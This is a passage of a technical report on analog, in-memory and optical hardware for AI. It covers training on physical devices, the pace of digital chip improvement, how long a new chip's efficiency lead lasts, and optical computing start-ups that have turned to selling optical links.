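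The method also needs four cells per weight, because $A$ and $C$ each use a pair. And it performs plain gradient descent, whereas developers usually train large language models with Adam, which keeps two running averages for every weight. Storing those averages digitally would bring back much of the data movement that the array avoids.

### Physics-aware training and equilibrium propagation

A less ambitious approach runs only the forward pass on the real device, with its noise and defects. A digital computer handles the backward pass, using a model of the device to calculate how to change its settings. *Deep physical neural networks enabled by a backpropagation algorithm* (2021) calls this physics-aware training. Momeni, Rahmani and colleagues (2024) explain in *Training of Physical Neural Networks* that the digital model can be imperfect, as long as its gradient points in roughly the right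 direction. Researchers have used the method on optical, mechanical and electronic systems, including an optical one with 10,000 parameters.

Physics-aware training makes a device more accurate, but it can't save much training energy. The forward pass is only a third of the arithmetic, so even if the device used no energy to run it, the total would fall by a factor of 1.5 at most.

Equilibrium propagation removes the need for a digital model. It works on circuits that settle into a state of lowest energy, such as networks of adjustable resistors:

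1. The chip applies the input and lets the circuit settle freely. The voltages at the output are the network's answer.
2. It nudges the output voltages slightly towards the correct answer and lets the circuit settle again.
3. Each resistor changes its conductance in proportion to the difference between the squares of its voltage in the two states.

If the voltage across a resistor is 0.30 in the free state and 0.32 in the nudged state, the squares are 0.0900 and 0.1024, so the resistor's conductance should fall in proportion to the difference, 0.0124. Each adjustment uses only that resistor's two voltages, and no error signal has to travel back through separate circuits. Ulmann, Bournez and colleagues (2026), in *Analog and hybrid computing in the 21st century*, add that the method can find reliable gradients even with imperfect devices, because both states come from the same circuit.

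The circuit has to store the free state while it settles into the nudged one. Some prototypes use two copies of the network for this, and others use external digital memory, which loses much of the energy saving. Momeni and colleagues cite a binary version that learned to classify MNIST's handwritten digits as well as software did. It ran on D-Wave's quantum hardware, which is built to find low-energy states, and relied on external memory. They estimate that training by physical dynamics could use four orders of magnitude less energy than training on GPUs. However, ordinary language models don't settle into an equilibrium, so developers would probably have to change the model as well as the hardware.

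The simplest method is to change one weight at a time and check whether the output improves. It needs no knowledge of the device, but the number of measurements grows with the number of weights, which rules it out for large models.

According to Momeni and colleagues, an ideal training method should work without a mathematical model of the hardware, train faster and with less energy than a digital computer, and cope with noise, drift and differences between devices. They conclude that no known method fully meets any of these three requirements.

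### Backpropagation on an optical chip

In 2023, Pai, Sun and colleagues trained a three-layer network with a four-port interferometer mesh (*Experimentally realized in situ backpropagation for deep learning in photonic neural networks*). Light travelled through the mesh in both directions, but the chip held the weights of only one layer at a time, and a digital computer computed the nonlinear functions.

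A group at Nokia Bell Labs put both the forward and backward passes on one silicon chip. Their paper, *Integrated Photonic Neural Network with On-Chip Backpropagation Training*, appeared in *Nature* in 2026. The details here come from the preprint, Ashtiani, Idjadi and Kim (2025), *Integrated photonic deep neural network with end-to-end on-chip backpropagation training*. The network has two inputs, eight hidden units and one output, for a total of 24 weights.

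Each signed weight is a pair of attenuators with opposite effects. The nonlinear function is harder to implement because backpropagation also needs its slope. The chip uses a function close to ReLU, which is zero for negative inputs and rises steadily for positive ones, so its slope is either 0 or 1. The chip computes the function with an attenuator that starts out nearly dark and lets through more light as the voltage rises. It computes the slope with the same kind of attenuator behind a much stronger amplifier, which makes the attenuator switch almost straight from dark to bright.

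The chip learned two tasks. The first was XOR, a logic function that is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. The second was to sort 200 points in a square into two classes, with diagonally opposite quarters in the same class. After 40 passes through 50 training points, the best accuracy was 92.5%, compared with 50% for guessing. When Ashtiani and colleagues repeated the experiment from five random starting points, on-chip training was about as accurate and consistent as a fully digital version, but weights trained digitally and then copied to the chip gave very uneven results.

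The experiment is good evidence that on-chip training can correct for manufacturing errors. But the digital training it was compared with did not account for those errors, so the experiment doesn't show that on-chip training is better than hardware-aware training. The term "end-to-end" is also slightly overstated, because a microcontroller stores results between layers, applies the final nonlinear function and calculates the loss.

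### Light in the training of larger models

Optics has helped train much larger digital networks. *Streamlined optical training of large-scale modern deep learning architectures* (Wang, Müller and colleagues, 2024) used direct feedback alignment, which replaces the transposed weights in the backward pass with fixed random numbers. The forward weights gradually adapt until the random feedback becomes useful. Each layer receives its error signal directly from the output, so it doesn't have to wait for the signal to pass back through later layers.

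Optics is well suited to multiplying by a random matrix, because a scattering material, such as the white paint in McMahon's example, does this passively. An array of tiny mirrors encodes the errors in a laser beam, the material scrambles the light, and a camera records the result. At full size, the machine handles a million inputs and two million outputs 340 times per second, using less than 30 watts. Its efficiency of about 50 TOPS/W applies only to multiplication by a random matrix.

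The group trained a transformer with 1.07 billion weights on film dialogue, and 330 million of those weights received optical error signals directly. Training took about 20 hours, while ordinary backpropagation took about 2 hours on the same model. The matrices in this task were only about 1,000 wide, far too small to use the machine's full capacity. The optical method roughly matched the speed of backpropagation only for a fully connected network with 96 layers of 3,080 neurons, where it took 13.09 milliseconds per example and backpropagation took 13.39.

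| Method | Network trained | Work done by the physical hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Tiki-Taka on resistive arrays | Fully connected, convolutional and LSTM networks | None; simulation only |
| Physics-aware training | Optical system with 10,000 parameters | Forward pass |
| Equilibrium propagation | Classifier for MNIST digits | Settling into both states |
| On-chip optical backpropagation | 24 weights | Most of both passes |
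| Optical direct feedback alignment | Transformer with 1.07 billion weights; fully connected network with 1.3 billion | Random multiplication of the errors |

Even the billion-weight networks are far from the frontier in both size and training data. A trillion-weight model is over 900 times larger. The transformer was trained on only 1.2 million tokens of film dialogue, in two passes, and each trillion tokens of a frontier training run is about 400,000 times as much text as both passes combined. A trillion-weight model also has about 40 billion times as many weights as the chip that carried out most of the training itself. In 2019, Gokmen and Haensch described the work on training with resistive arrays as mainly simulations, with some limited hardware demonstrations.

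### Mortal computation

A network trained on one imperfect device may be less accurate on others, because its weights can adapt to that device's faults. For example, if one cell conducts 5% too much, training might lower a neighbouring weight to compensate. On a chip without the faulty cell, the lowered weight would introduce an error.

In 2022 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, used the term "mortal computation" for computation whose learned weights are useful only for one piece of hardware, so that it "dies with the hardware", as quoted in *Consciousness qua Mortal Computation* (2024). Digital weights are immortal in this sense because any suitable chip can run them. Hinton's trade-off, as *A Review of Neuroscience-Inspired Machine Learning* (2024) explains, is that hardware can save energy by using its natural physics, and learning can work around the differences between devices,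 but the trained network then works only on one device. *The Predictive Forward-Forward Algorithm* (2023) acknowledges that developers could no longer copy such a network to millions of machines, but argues that the energy savings could still be substantial.

Training would also be slower if weights couldn't be copied. Developers of large digital models split the data among many processors that hold identical weights. Each processor computes a gradient from its own share, and all of them apply the average, so every copy learns from all the data. Analog chips with individually tuned weights can't combine their weight updates as easily, because each chip's updates partly correct for its own faults.

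The usual view is that hardware-aware training keeps weights portable because it exposes the network to many random errors instead of the errors of one chip. Ulmann and colleagues argue instead that developers must train, or at least fine-tune, a model on the system that will run it. This seems too strong for arrays that multiply matrices in the ordinary way, given the results from IBM's speech chip and the analog version of Phi-3-mini. Momeni and colleagues also find that adding random noise to a digital model is often enough if the hardware has no serious defects or strong nonlinear behaviour. The usual view is less convincing for devices that compute with more complicated physics, because they are hard to simulate accurately.

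However, hardware-aware training does not reduce the computation needed for training. It solves the copying problem by giving up analog training, so digital computers do all the training, with extra work to simulate the errors.

### How much of the compute is inference

If training stays digital, analog and optical hardware can compete only for the rest of frontier compute. Ulmann and colleagues write that inference can account for more than 90% of total energy and cost when a model runs at scale. That figure covers machine learning in general. It is better treated as a high case for a frontier developer, which keeps training new models and running experiments.

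The total energy saved depends heavily on the share used for inference. If new hardware cut inference energy tenfold, a developer that used 90% of its energy for inference would reduce its total by a factor of 5.3. At 50% the factor would be 1.8, and at 30% it would be 1.4.

Reinforcement learning combines inference and training. The model generates many answers, a grader scores them, and an update makes the better answers more likely. Generating the answers is ordinary inference, so an analog chip could do it if it could load new weights after each update. Phase-change memory might make this possible. If all the cores on IBM's 64-core chip wrote their weights at once, reloading would take well under a second, and 10,000 updates of up to 30 pulses each would use only a small part of a cell's life. Flash cells could wear out within a single training run.

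Noise is probably the bigger obstacle, because the outputs would come from a slightly distorted copy of the model while the digital computer would calculate updates for the exact one. Developers would have to correct for the mismatch or accept less reliable learning.

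## How fast digital chips are improving

A new kind of chip has to beat the digital chips on sale when it ships, and by then the GPU it was compared with when announced may be two generations old. SMART-AIMC's simulated lead, for example, falls from 3.8-fold over the B200 to about 2.3-fold over Rubin, by the estimate below. Rubin systems are already shipping, and NVIDIA expects to sell $20 billion worth in one quarter, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia expects to sell $20 billion of Vera Rubin systems in Q3*.

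### Growth per joule and per dollar

Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (updated November 2026) gives two inconsistent figures for how fast the energy efficiency of leading chips is improving. The first is growth of roughly 40% a year in operations per joule, which would double efficiency every 2.1 years. The second is a doubling time of about 2.7 years, which would mean growth of 29% a year. The second may be the newer estimate, since the 40% goes back at least to Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024), which pairs it with a doubling time of two years.

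Comparisons of individual chips support the lower rate. By Epoch AI's figures, the B200 of 2024 does about three times as many operations per watt as the A100 of 2020, or 32% more a year. gu-log's *NVIDIA's Compute Magic* (2026), a blog post that summarises data from the analysis firm SemiAnalysis, reports that dense 8-bit operations per watt rose 47% from Hopper (the H100's generation) to Blackwell and 83% from Blackwell to Rubin. Together these make a 2.7-fold gain between 2022 and 2026, or 28% a year. About 30% a year therefore seems a reasonable estimate for the chips themselves, with 40% as a high case.

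Performance per dollar has recently grown faster. Epoch AI estimates that the average dollar spent on AI chips bought 49% more performance each year from 2023 to 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 36% to 66%. The estimate weights each operation by its number of bits, so doing twice as many operations at half the precision doesn't count as an improvement. Growth was 6% a year until mid-2024, after which performance per dollar roughly doubled every year as buyers switched to Blackwell. Since the early 2010s, it has grown 32% a year, doubling about every 2.5 years. This longer trend may be a better guide to the 2030s than three years that end with a very successful generation of chips.

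Epoch AI's price data also cover Google's and Amazon's chips. If performance per dollar is set to 1 for an H100 at its 2025 price, it is 2.3 for the GB300 (a later Blackwell product), 4.4 for Amazon's Trainium2 and 5.9 for Google's TPU v6e. The data use sale prices for NVIDIA but procurement costs for Google and Amazon, so NVIDIA's profit margin probably explains much of the gap. A start-up whose chip gave 2.5 times the GB300's performance per dollar would only match what Google already gets from its own chips, and NVIDIA could cut its prices in response.

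### Transistors, number formats and design

Performance per chip has grown by about 60% a year since 2015, according to Epoch AI. In *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years*, Rahman found growth of 36% a year at a fixed 16-bit precision and attributed it to more transistors, better manufacturing and designs specialised for AI. An Epoch AI post introducing its hardware database puts growth in the raw number of operations at about 20% a year. On a logarithmic scale, where yearly gains add up, these slower trends account for 39% to 65% of the total growth. Tensor cores and narrower number formats account for the rest. The split is rough because the three figures may not cover the same chips or years.

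Narrower formats have contributed even more to recent gains in efficiency. The B200 is three times as efficient as the A100 at 16 bits, and switching the B200 from 16 to 4 bits makes it another four times as efficient, for a combined gain of a factor of 12. But Epoch AI thinks chip designers had captured most of the easy gains from lower precision by 2025, and that formats have little or no room to shrink below 4 bits.

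NVIDIA seems to have designed Rubin largely around narrow number formats. Mujtaba (2026) reports in *NVIDIA Rubin GPUs Bring 10x Increase in Agentic AI Performance Versus Blackwell* that Rubin has 336 billion transistors, about 1.6 times as many as Blackwell's 208 billion. Rubin's 16-bit throughput is 1.8 times the B200's, only slightly more than the extra transistors would explain, but its 8-bit throughput is 3.9 times the B200's.

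The table compares peak efficiency without sparsity, in TOPS/W. The H100's 8-bit figure assumes that the chip runs twice as fast at 8 bits as at 16. Rubin's 8-bit figure comes from applying gu-log's two percentage gains to the H100, which implies that a Rubin GPU draws about 2,300 watts. Rubin's other figures assume the same power draw.

| Chip | 16-bit | 8-bit | 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA A100 (2020) | 0.75 | – | – |
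| NVIDIA H100 (2022) | 1.4 | 2.8 | – |
| Meta MTIA (by 2024) | 2.1 | – | – |
| NVIDIA B200 (2024) | 2.25 | 4.5 | 9 |
| NVIDIA Rubin (2026) | 1.7 | 7.5 | 15 |

If the power estimate is right, Rubin is less efficient than the B200 at 16 bits, unless it draws much less than its full power in that format. A challenger that needs high precision therefore competes against slower digital progress than one that works at 4 or 8 bits. This is a disadvantage for analog hardware, which is best suited to low precision.

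Better design can still improve chips without new formats, and AI systems now do some of the design work. 智东西's *AWS年终技术演讲炸场！自研AI芯片性能飙10倍，智能体重构云计算底座* (2026) reports that Amazon's AI agents ran hundreds of power-saving experiments in parallel. In less than a week, they made one important circuit 30% more efficient, a job that used to take months. The gain for a whole chip would be smaller, but chip companies could repeat the process on many circuits.

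### What vendors have announced

Amazon now aims for Trainium4 to have ten times the computing performance and five times the memory bandwidth of Trainium3, up from targets of six and four times a year ago. EconoTimes' *Amazon Says Trainium4 Could Reach 10x Trainium3 Performance in 2027* (2026) puts the launch in the second half of 2027, about two years after Trainium3 began shipping. The tenfold figure doesn't cover power use, and some of the gain probably comes from faster 4-bit arithmetic. *The Everything Store Now Sells Annapurna Silicon* (Xie, Ahmad and Chu, 2026) reports that Trainium3 already beats the GB300 on performance per dollar in InferenceX, a benchmark for running AI models.

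Google's TPUs are also improving quickly. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, Broadcom shipped about 65% more of them in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, while the total computing power shipped doubled. The average TPU shipped was therefore about 21% more powerful than a quarter earlier.

The gains NVIDIA claims for complete systems are much larger than the gains in its chips' peak efficiency. *Nvidia details AI rack strategy with Vera Rubin NVL72* (Hsiao, 2026) cites ten times as many tokens per megawatt for the Vera Rubin rack as for the equivalent Blackwell rack. NVIDIA's *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt* reports a 30-fold gain over the GB300 rack when AI agents write code. Faster memory, faster links between chips and better software can all raise tokens per megawatt without changing TOPS/W. NVIDIA also chooses the workload, and a comparison at a speed the older rack can barely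 reach will give a very large ratio.

Epoch AI's more modest estimate is that the world's capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Each unit of 8-bit compute therefore provided about 1.8 times as much capacity for running agents. One year is too short to establish a trend, but the difference suggests that TOPS/W understates how fast digital computing is improving. Challengers could adopt some of the software improvements, though probably not all of them. McMahon points out that programmers have spent over 50 years designing algorithms, often specifically for electronic hardware.

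Digital chip roadmaps can slip. NVIDIA has reportedly replaced a four-die version of Rubin Ultra, its next GPU, with a simpler design because of manufacturing concerns (Shilov, 2026, *Nvidia reportedly cancels quad-die Rubin Ultra GPU in favor of dual-GPU design*). Its larger Kyber racks are also rumoured to be arriving in 2028 instead of 2027. The company's chief executive did not address those rumours, according to Shilov (2026) in *Nvidia's Huang vows to deliver 'giant amounts' of Vera Rubin*.

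### Memory is improving more slowly

Arithmetic throughput has grown faster than memory bandwidth for years. *Latest Trends in Machine Learning Hardware Performance* (Adrian, 2025) summarises an Epoch AI analysis in which computing performance doubled every 2.3 years and memory bandwidth every 4.1 years, or about 18% a year. Recent chips have improved faster than that, but the gap is still growing. Rubin has 2.75 times the B200's memory bandwidth, at 22 terabytes per second, and 3.9 times its 8-bit throughput. With 8-bit weights, the B200 needs to decode for about 280 users at once to keep its tensor cores busy, and Rubin needs about 400.

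The energy needed to read each bit from memory has hardly changed. By Olgun and colleagues' figures, HBM4, the memory in Rubin, uses only 3–10% less energy per bit than the H200's memory, which is about two years older. At 22 terabytes per second, HBM4 would draw roughly 1,100 to 1,200 watts, about half of Rubin's estimated power.

Designs that keep weights in place may lose their advantage in arithmetic within a few years, but their saving in memory energy could last much longer if digital chips keep relying on HBM.

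### How long a lead lasts

Suppose a new chip is $L$ times as efficient as the best digital chip, and digital chips improve by a factor of $r$ each year. After $t$ years the lead has shrunk to $L/r^t$. It disappears when $r^t = L$, so it lasts

$$T = \frac{\ln L}{\ln r}$$

years. At an illustrative 1.35 times a year, a tenfold lead lasts 7.7 years and a fivefold lead 5.4. The table uses the measured rates instead: Epoch AI's two figures for energy efficiency (29% and 40%) and its recent figure for performance per dollar (49%).

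| Initial lead | 29% a year | 40% a year | 49% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 2.7 years | 2.1 years | 1.7 years |
| 5 times | 6.3 | 4.8 | 4.0 |
| 10 times | 9.0 | 6.8 | 5.8 |
| 100 times | 17.9 | 13.7 | 11.5 |

A new design's lead over a digital chip starts to shrink when the digital chip comes out, even if the new design comes out later. SMART-AIMC's 3.8-fold lead over the B200 would last four to five years, until 2028 or 2029, which leaves little time to turn a simulation into a product. Microsoft's projected 500 TOPS/W is 111 times the B200's 8-bit peak. If the machine can be built, its lead would last until sometime between 2038 and 2042.

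Buyers also need a chip's efficiency lead to last after they install it. Epoch AI found a median of 3.9 years between a leading chip's release and the publication of the last frontier model trained on it. Digital chips become 2.7 to 3.7 times as efficient in that time. An analog, in-memory or optical chip would need at least that large a lead at launch to keep up with newer digital chips over a similar working life.

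The formula assumes that the challenger does not improve. If it improves by a factor of $c$ each year, $r$ becomes $r/c$. If the challenger improves by 20% a year and digital chips by 40%, a tenfold lead would disappear in about 15 years. A challenger that matches the digital rate would keep its lead indefinitely, but it would probably need comparable spending on research and manufacturing.

### How far CMOS can still go

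Nearly all digital chips use CMOS transistors, and physics limits how little energy they can use. An Epoch AI study, *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* by Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), estimated that limit by adding up the energy lost in switching transistors, charging the wires between them and leakage. It starts from Landauer's principle, which says that erasing one bit takes at least

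$$kT\ln 2 \approx 2.9 \times 10^{-21} \text{ joules}$$

at room temperature. Real circuits need far more, because thermal noise would swamp such a weak signal. The study's central estimate for the limit is $4.7 \times 10^{15}$ 4-bit operations per joule, or 4,700 TOPS/W, which it puts at about 200 times the efficiency of processors at the time.

The 200-fold figure implies a starting point of about 23 TOPS/W at 4 bits. That is roughly 16 times the H100's 16-bit efficiency, so the calculation probably assumes that energy falls with the square of the number of bits, as it roughly does in a bare multiplier. The B200 is only four times as efficient at 4 bits as at 16. Relative to their actual 4-bit peaks, the B200 has room to improve about 520-fold and Rubin about 310-fold.

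At 40% a year, efficiency would take until about 2039 to grow 200-fold from its 2023 level. At 29% a year, a 310-fold gain from Rubin would take until about 2048. Progress would probably slow well before chips reached the limit, so a marked slowdown in the 2030s is plausible but far from certain.

Much of the remaining room for improvement is outside the transistors. McMahon puts the energy needed to switch a transistor at under 10 attojoules (0.01 femtojoules). A B200 uses 444 femtojoules for an 8-bit MAC, which is enough for at least 44,000 switches, but a simple 8-bit multiplier has only about 2,000 transistors. The rest of the energy goes to wires, registers, memory and control, which engineers can improve even if transistors stop getting better.

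### If digital progress slows

If digital chips improved more slowly, a lead over them would be much more valuable. At 10% a year, a tenfold advantage would last 24 years instead of seven to nine. Developers of analog and optical chips would have time to fix their first products, and investors would have longer to recover their money. McMahon thinks the expected improvements in CMOS are already too small to meet demand from neural networks, whose weight counts have grown much faster than hardware has improved.

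A slowdown in CMOS would also hold back analog and optical machines, because they rely on it for their converters and digital circuits, which use most of the power of IBM's 64-core chip. Research chips built on older processes could still catch up by moving to newer ones, although their analog circuits would gain less than digital logic does.

Digital designers can also copy the main idea of in-memory computing, which is to move weights less. Based on Karfakis and colleagues' figures for the A100, keeping all the weights in SRAM instead of HBM could cut the energy used to read them to about an eighth, without any analog arithmetic.

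Amazon has started to sell access to hardware of this kind. Its Trainium3SR system uses ordinary Trainium3 chips for prefill and a new SRAM-based chip for decode, according to Dotson (2026) in *AWS unveils Trainium3SR to bring faster inference*. Amazon's Ergo model produces 400 tokens per second on Trainium3 alone and up to 2,200 with the SRAM chips. Ergo has 1.1 trillion weights and uses 55 billion of them per token, according to Xie and colleagues.

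SRAM has the same capacity problem as a weight-stationary analog chip. At 4 bits per weight, Ergo takes up 550 gigabytes, so holding it in SRAM would take a lot of silicon. The digital design is easier to manage, though, because it gives exact results and can load a new model quickly. Stacking DRAM on digital processors, as in Pan and colleagues' Stratum design, offers much more capacity. Digital in-memory computing is another option.

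The most extreme option is to build the weights into the chip's wiring. Such a chip never has to read a weight, and multiplying by a known number takes very little logic. Of the eight magnitudes in the 4-bit format, zero needs no circuit, and 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 only shift the binary digits of the activation, which takes only wires. The other three (1.5, 3 and 6) each need one addition, such as $6x = 4x + 2x$. Taalas, a Canadian start-up, has built the weights of Llama 3.1 8B, one of Meta's smaller models, into a chip this way.

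A hard-wired chip can't run a new model, so its owner has to order new chips whenever the weights change. Flash and phase-change arrays are reprogrammable, which is an advantage if a company updates its models every few months. They would still have to compete with SRAM and stacked-memory chips, which are just as flexible and have no analog noise.

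## Optical computing companies and their move to optical links

*Photonic Computing for Sale* (Cartlidge, January 2023) counted about a dozen start-ups that were trying to sell optical processors and had together raised hundreds of millions of dollars. Several of the best known have since turned to optical links, which carry data as light between chips that compute electronically. The companies that still compute with light are mostly at the stage of demonstrations and pilot projects, and those that give dates expect commercial systems or volume production in 2027 or 2028.

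### Luminous Computing

Luminous started in 2018 with a plan to do AI arithmetic with light, based on research at Princeton University. By 2019 it had raised $9 million from investors including Bill Gates. Its co-founder Mitchell Nahmias told MIT Technology Review that the company's prototype was a thousand times more energy-efficient than other leading AI chips. Dirk Englund, an MIT professor who advised its rival Lightmatter, warned that Luminous might struggle to manage all the lasers, modulators and other devices once it increased production.

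Luminous dropped the plan soon afterwards, probably in late 2019 or early 2020. Marcus Gomez, its chief executive, explained the decision to The Next Platform in March 2022, calling optical computing "a really cool science project" that might matter by 2030, at least for computing outside data centres. He estimated that an A100 spends only 10–20% of its time on arithmetic and most of the rest on memory and communication. If he was right, even infinitely fast arithmetic would make the chip at most 1.25 times as fast.

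Luminous's new plan was to design its own digital chips and build a whole supercomputer from them, using light to carry data between the chips. The company had nearly 90 employees and had just raised another $105 million. It expected to sell production systems within 24 months, by March 2024, and Gomez said the systems might train models 100 to 1,000 times larger than any other hardware could in the next five years.

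By September 2023 Luminous was promoting a much more conventional product, a card with over a terabyte of DDR (ordinary server memory) for running AI models. Aware, a software company, announced a partnership to use the cards and did not mention optics. A month later Enosemi (2023) launched with a licence to sell Luminous's optical designs. AMD (2025) then bought Enosemi to speed up its work on co-packaged optics, which are optical links inside the same package as a processor or switch.

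Luminous seems to have closed without announcing it. Nahmias co-founded another chip company in November 2023, and The Org's *Mitchell Nahmias* lists his job at Luminous as ending in January 2025. Patent Leaderboard's *Mitchell A. Nahmias* shows US patents in the company's name as late as August 2025, but patents can take years to issue, so they are poor evidence that a company is still operating. Luminous raised about $125 million in total. Neither its optical processor nor its supercomputer appears to have reached customers, and only its link designs have a clear later use.

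### Lightmatter

Three MIT researchers founded Lightmatter in 2017, also to compute with light. The company presented its optical processor, Envise, in 2020 and an optical interconnect called Passage in 2021. According to Lightmatter's *Building What Comes Next*, the plan from then on was to solve the interconnect problem first and then transform computing.

Lightmatter kept working on both optical computing and optical links. It announced a test version of Envise in November 2022, when it had raised more than $115 million. Nicholas Harris, its chief executive, told Cartlidge that the founders had realised they "would hit a wall" because they couldn't feed data to an optical processor quickly enough. He still thought optical computing was worth pursuing because it had a larger payoff than optical communication, though it was a much harder problem.

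The company then raised far more money, bringing its total to $850 million and its valuation to $4.4 billion by the end of 2024. When it published its *Nature* paper on the optical processor in 2025, it introduced the results by saying that today "the problem to solve is interconnecting millions of chips". It conceded in the same article that data transfer would limit efficiency even if arithmetic used almost no energy.

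By then, Lightmatter had built servers that each hold up to eight optical processors and two Intel processors. Eight servers fill a rack. At the published speed, the 64 optical processors in a full rack would do about 4,200 trillion 16-bit operations per second, slightly less than two B200s.

The company's website still lists Envise, but offers updates instead of a release date. The site advertises 262 trillion operations per watt, about 310 times the efficiency implied by the processor's published speed and power. The units are probably wrong, because the number is almost exactly four times the processor's 65.5 trillion operations per second. It looks like a speed, either at a higher clock rate or for several processors.

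The roadmap schedules Passage for production systems in 2026, with optics mounted close to the processor package, then inside it from 2027. Envise returns only in "2030+", at least ten years after it was first presented. The work on links seems roughly on schedule. In October 2026 Lightmatter (2026) showed co-packaged Passage optics in two server-rack trays, one for a network switch and one for AI processors.

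### Lightelligence, Salience Labs and Celestial AI

Lightelligence, known in China as Xizhi Technology, grew out of the same MIT research as Lightmatter. It released the first version of PACE in 2021, after giving up on a single large mesh of interferometers. Huaiyu Meng, its chief technology officer, told Cartlidge that the phases of the light were too hard to keep steady across the whole mesh, and that a fault in one interferometer was hard to isolate.

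The company said PACE solved a max-cut problem over 100 times faster than the best GPUs. Solving a max-cut problem means dividing the points of a network into two groups with as many connections as possible between them. Harris, who was not a neutral judge, said that if the claim held for large problems, it would be like claiming cold fusion. PACE's published results are still for small problems of this general type.

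By January 2023 Lightelligence had raised about $200 million and employed about 200 people. A more powerful chip for recognising images and objects was due around the end of 2022. The company's later Tianshu card has an array four times the size of PACE's. Lightelligence has also added link products. Cignal AI's *Optical Component Startup Tracker* (2026) lists its optical interposer (a base layer that carries light between chips) and its optical version of PCIe, the standard connection between a server and its cards.

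Salience Labs, a spin-off from the University of Oxford, moved more completely from optical computing to optical links. It started with an optical form of in-memory computing, in which patches of phase-change material represent the weights by how much light they let through. Its founder Harish Bhaskaran expected a first prototype by the end of 2023 and a commercial device a couple of years later. He also said it was not yet clear that any application would give such chips an unambiguous advantage over digital ones.

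Salience now markets itself as a maker of optical circuit switches. An optical circuit switch sets up a path for the light itself, whereas a conventional switch converts the light to an electrical signal, routes it, and converts it back. Each path only has to be open or closed, so the switch needs far less precision than an array of optical weights. *Salience Labs raises $125M for optical AI switches, then expands in California* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company launched a 32-port switch in spring 2026 and showed a 64-port version in September. Its investors include the venture arms of AMD and Intel. It has named no customer, and the 128- and 256-port switches that the $125M is meant to fund have no release date.

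Celestial AI raised over $330 million for Photonic Fabric, which connects chips to one another and to memory. Cignal AI attributes Celestial's valuation of more than $1 billion almost entirely to large cloud companies' decision to design the technology into their hardware. Marvell, a maker of networking chips, bought Celestial in December 2025.

Two older optical companies went in other directions. LightOn, in France, built processors that used random scattering of light, then left hardware and now sells generative AI software. Optalysys, in Leeds, uses light to calculate Fourier transforms, which split a signal into waves of different frequencies. The transforms speed up fully homomorphic encryption, a way to process data without decrypting it. By January 2023, Optalysys had raised about £10 million. At the time, it predicted that its chips would be about 500 times faster than electronic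 ones and hoped to release a product in 2025. Its target market is encryption, so even a successful product would add little to AI computing.

### Why links were easier to sell

Data have to travel between chips however the arithmetic is done. Over longer distances, data centres already convert electrical bits to light and back, so an optical link beside the processor mostly moves an existing conversion closer to the chip. An optical processor, by contrast, adds conversions to arithmetic that a digital chip can do without them.

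A link also needs much less precision than an analog multiplier. Many data-centre links use four levels of brightness, each representing two bits. By the shot-noise rule from the section on noise, a detector needs about 16 photons to tell four levels apart and 65,536 to tell 256 levels apart. Real receivers need more photons in both cases, but the difference remains large. The sender can also add check bits, which let the receiver correct occasional errors. Checking an analog multiplier's output takes more work, because nobody knows the right answer in advance.

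The number of optical components in a link depends on how much data it carries. Ayar Labs, a Californian company that has worked on links since 2015, makes a chip with eight optical ports that together carry 2 trillion bits per second. By contrast, an optical processor needs 67 million weights to hold an 8,192-by-8,192 layer. Ryan Hamerly, who designed optical neural networks at MIT, told Cartlidge that optical components will never be packed as densely as electronic ones, because the wavelength of light limits how small they can be.

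Customers can use optical links with the chips and software they already have, but a new processor needs a compiler to translate existing programs for it. Gomez said that even Luminous's digital supercomputer had "a fairly hard compiler problem to solve". Ayar Labs follows existing industry standards to make its links easier to adopt.

Optical links have still been slow to sell. Cignal AI explains that makers of AI hardware avoid unproven parts while the existing ones work, but suppliers can't prove a part at scale until a large customer takes the risk. In early 2023, Ayar Labs expected to reach full production by the end of 2026. In September 2026, it raised another $150 million, partly to validate its products and prepare for manufacturing (Nordqvist, 2026, *Ayar Labs adds $150 million to bring optical links closer*). It therefore looks unlikely to meet its 2026 target.

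The large potential market keeps investors interested. Ayar Labs raised $650 million in 2026. *Lumilens Leaves Stealth Mode*, in Optics and Photonics News, reports that Lumilens, founded in 2024, has raised more than $700 million and has begun shipping links to AI data centres under a multi-billion-dollar deal. Stanciuc cites a forecast that spending on switches for AI networks will total nearly $1 trillion from 2026 to 2030.

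Companies may have moved to optical links because customers were ready to pay for them, so the move alone doesn't show that optical computing can't work. Gomez and Harris both gave a reason that is more damaging to optical computing. They thought data could not reach the processor fast enough, and a better optical multiplier would not fix that. Good optical links could ease the problem for optical processors, but they would also help GPUs, which are already in use and would benefit first.

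### Companies still computing with light

Four companies outside China show the range of current designs.

| Company | Optical hardware | Claimed gain | Use so far | Next dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q.ANT (Germany) | Matrix multiplication and Fourier transforms on a chip | No figure given at launch | Pilot with the cloud company IONOS | Commercial systems in second half of 2027 |
| Ceres (US) | 256-by-256 array of detectors | Up to 100 times the energy efficiency | No commercial use | Demonstration in March 2027, volume production in late 2028 |
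| Neurophos (US) | 1,000-by-1,000 array of modulators | 50 times the energy efficiency and computing density of Blackwell | Test chips with large cloud companies | Production in mid-2028 |
| Lumai (UK) | Light passing through open space, inside a server | Up to 90% less energy | Server launched in April 2026 | – |

Q.ANT argues that optical hardware should perform functions that suit light, instead of only copying the multiplications that digital chips do. Its NPU Gen 2+ processor, unveiled on 17 November 2026, calculates a Fourier transform in a single pass of light. The company showed it running a language model together with an AMD GPU, with the transform replacing an attention layer. Q.ANT says such functions could let models use fewer weights and less data. Programmers can test their software in a simulator or, through the IONOS pilot, on real hardware.

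A Fourier transform suits optics because its matrix never changes, so the chip has no weights to load. But digital chips can use the fast Fourier transform, a standard algorithm that needs on the order of 10,000 multiplications to transform 1,024 numbers, compared with about a million for multiplying by the full matrix. The optical version therefore replaces only about a hundredth of the digital work that the size of the matrix suggests. A fixed transform also mixes every text in the same way, whereas attention weights earlier tokens according to the text. Developers would have to train models around the Fourier layer and show that they are as capable as ordinary ones.

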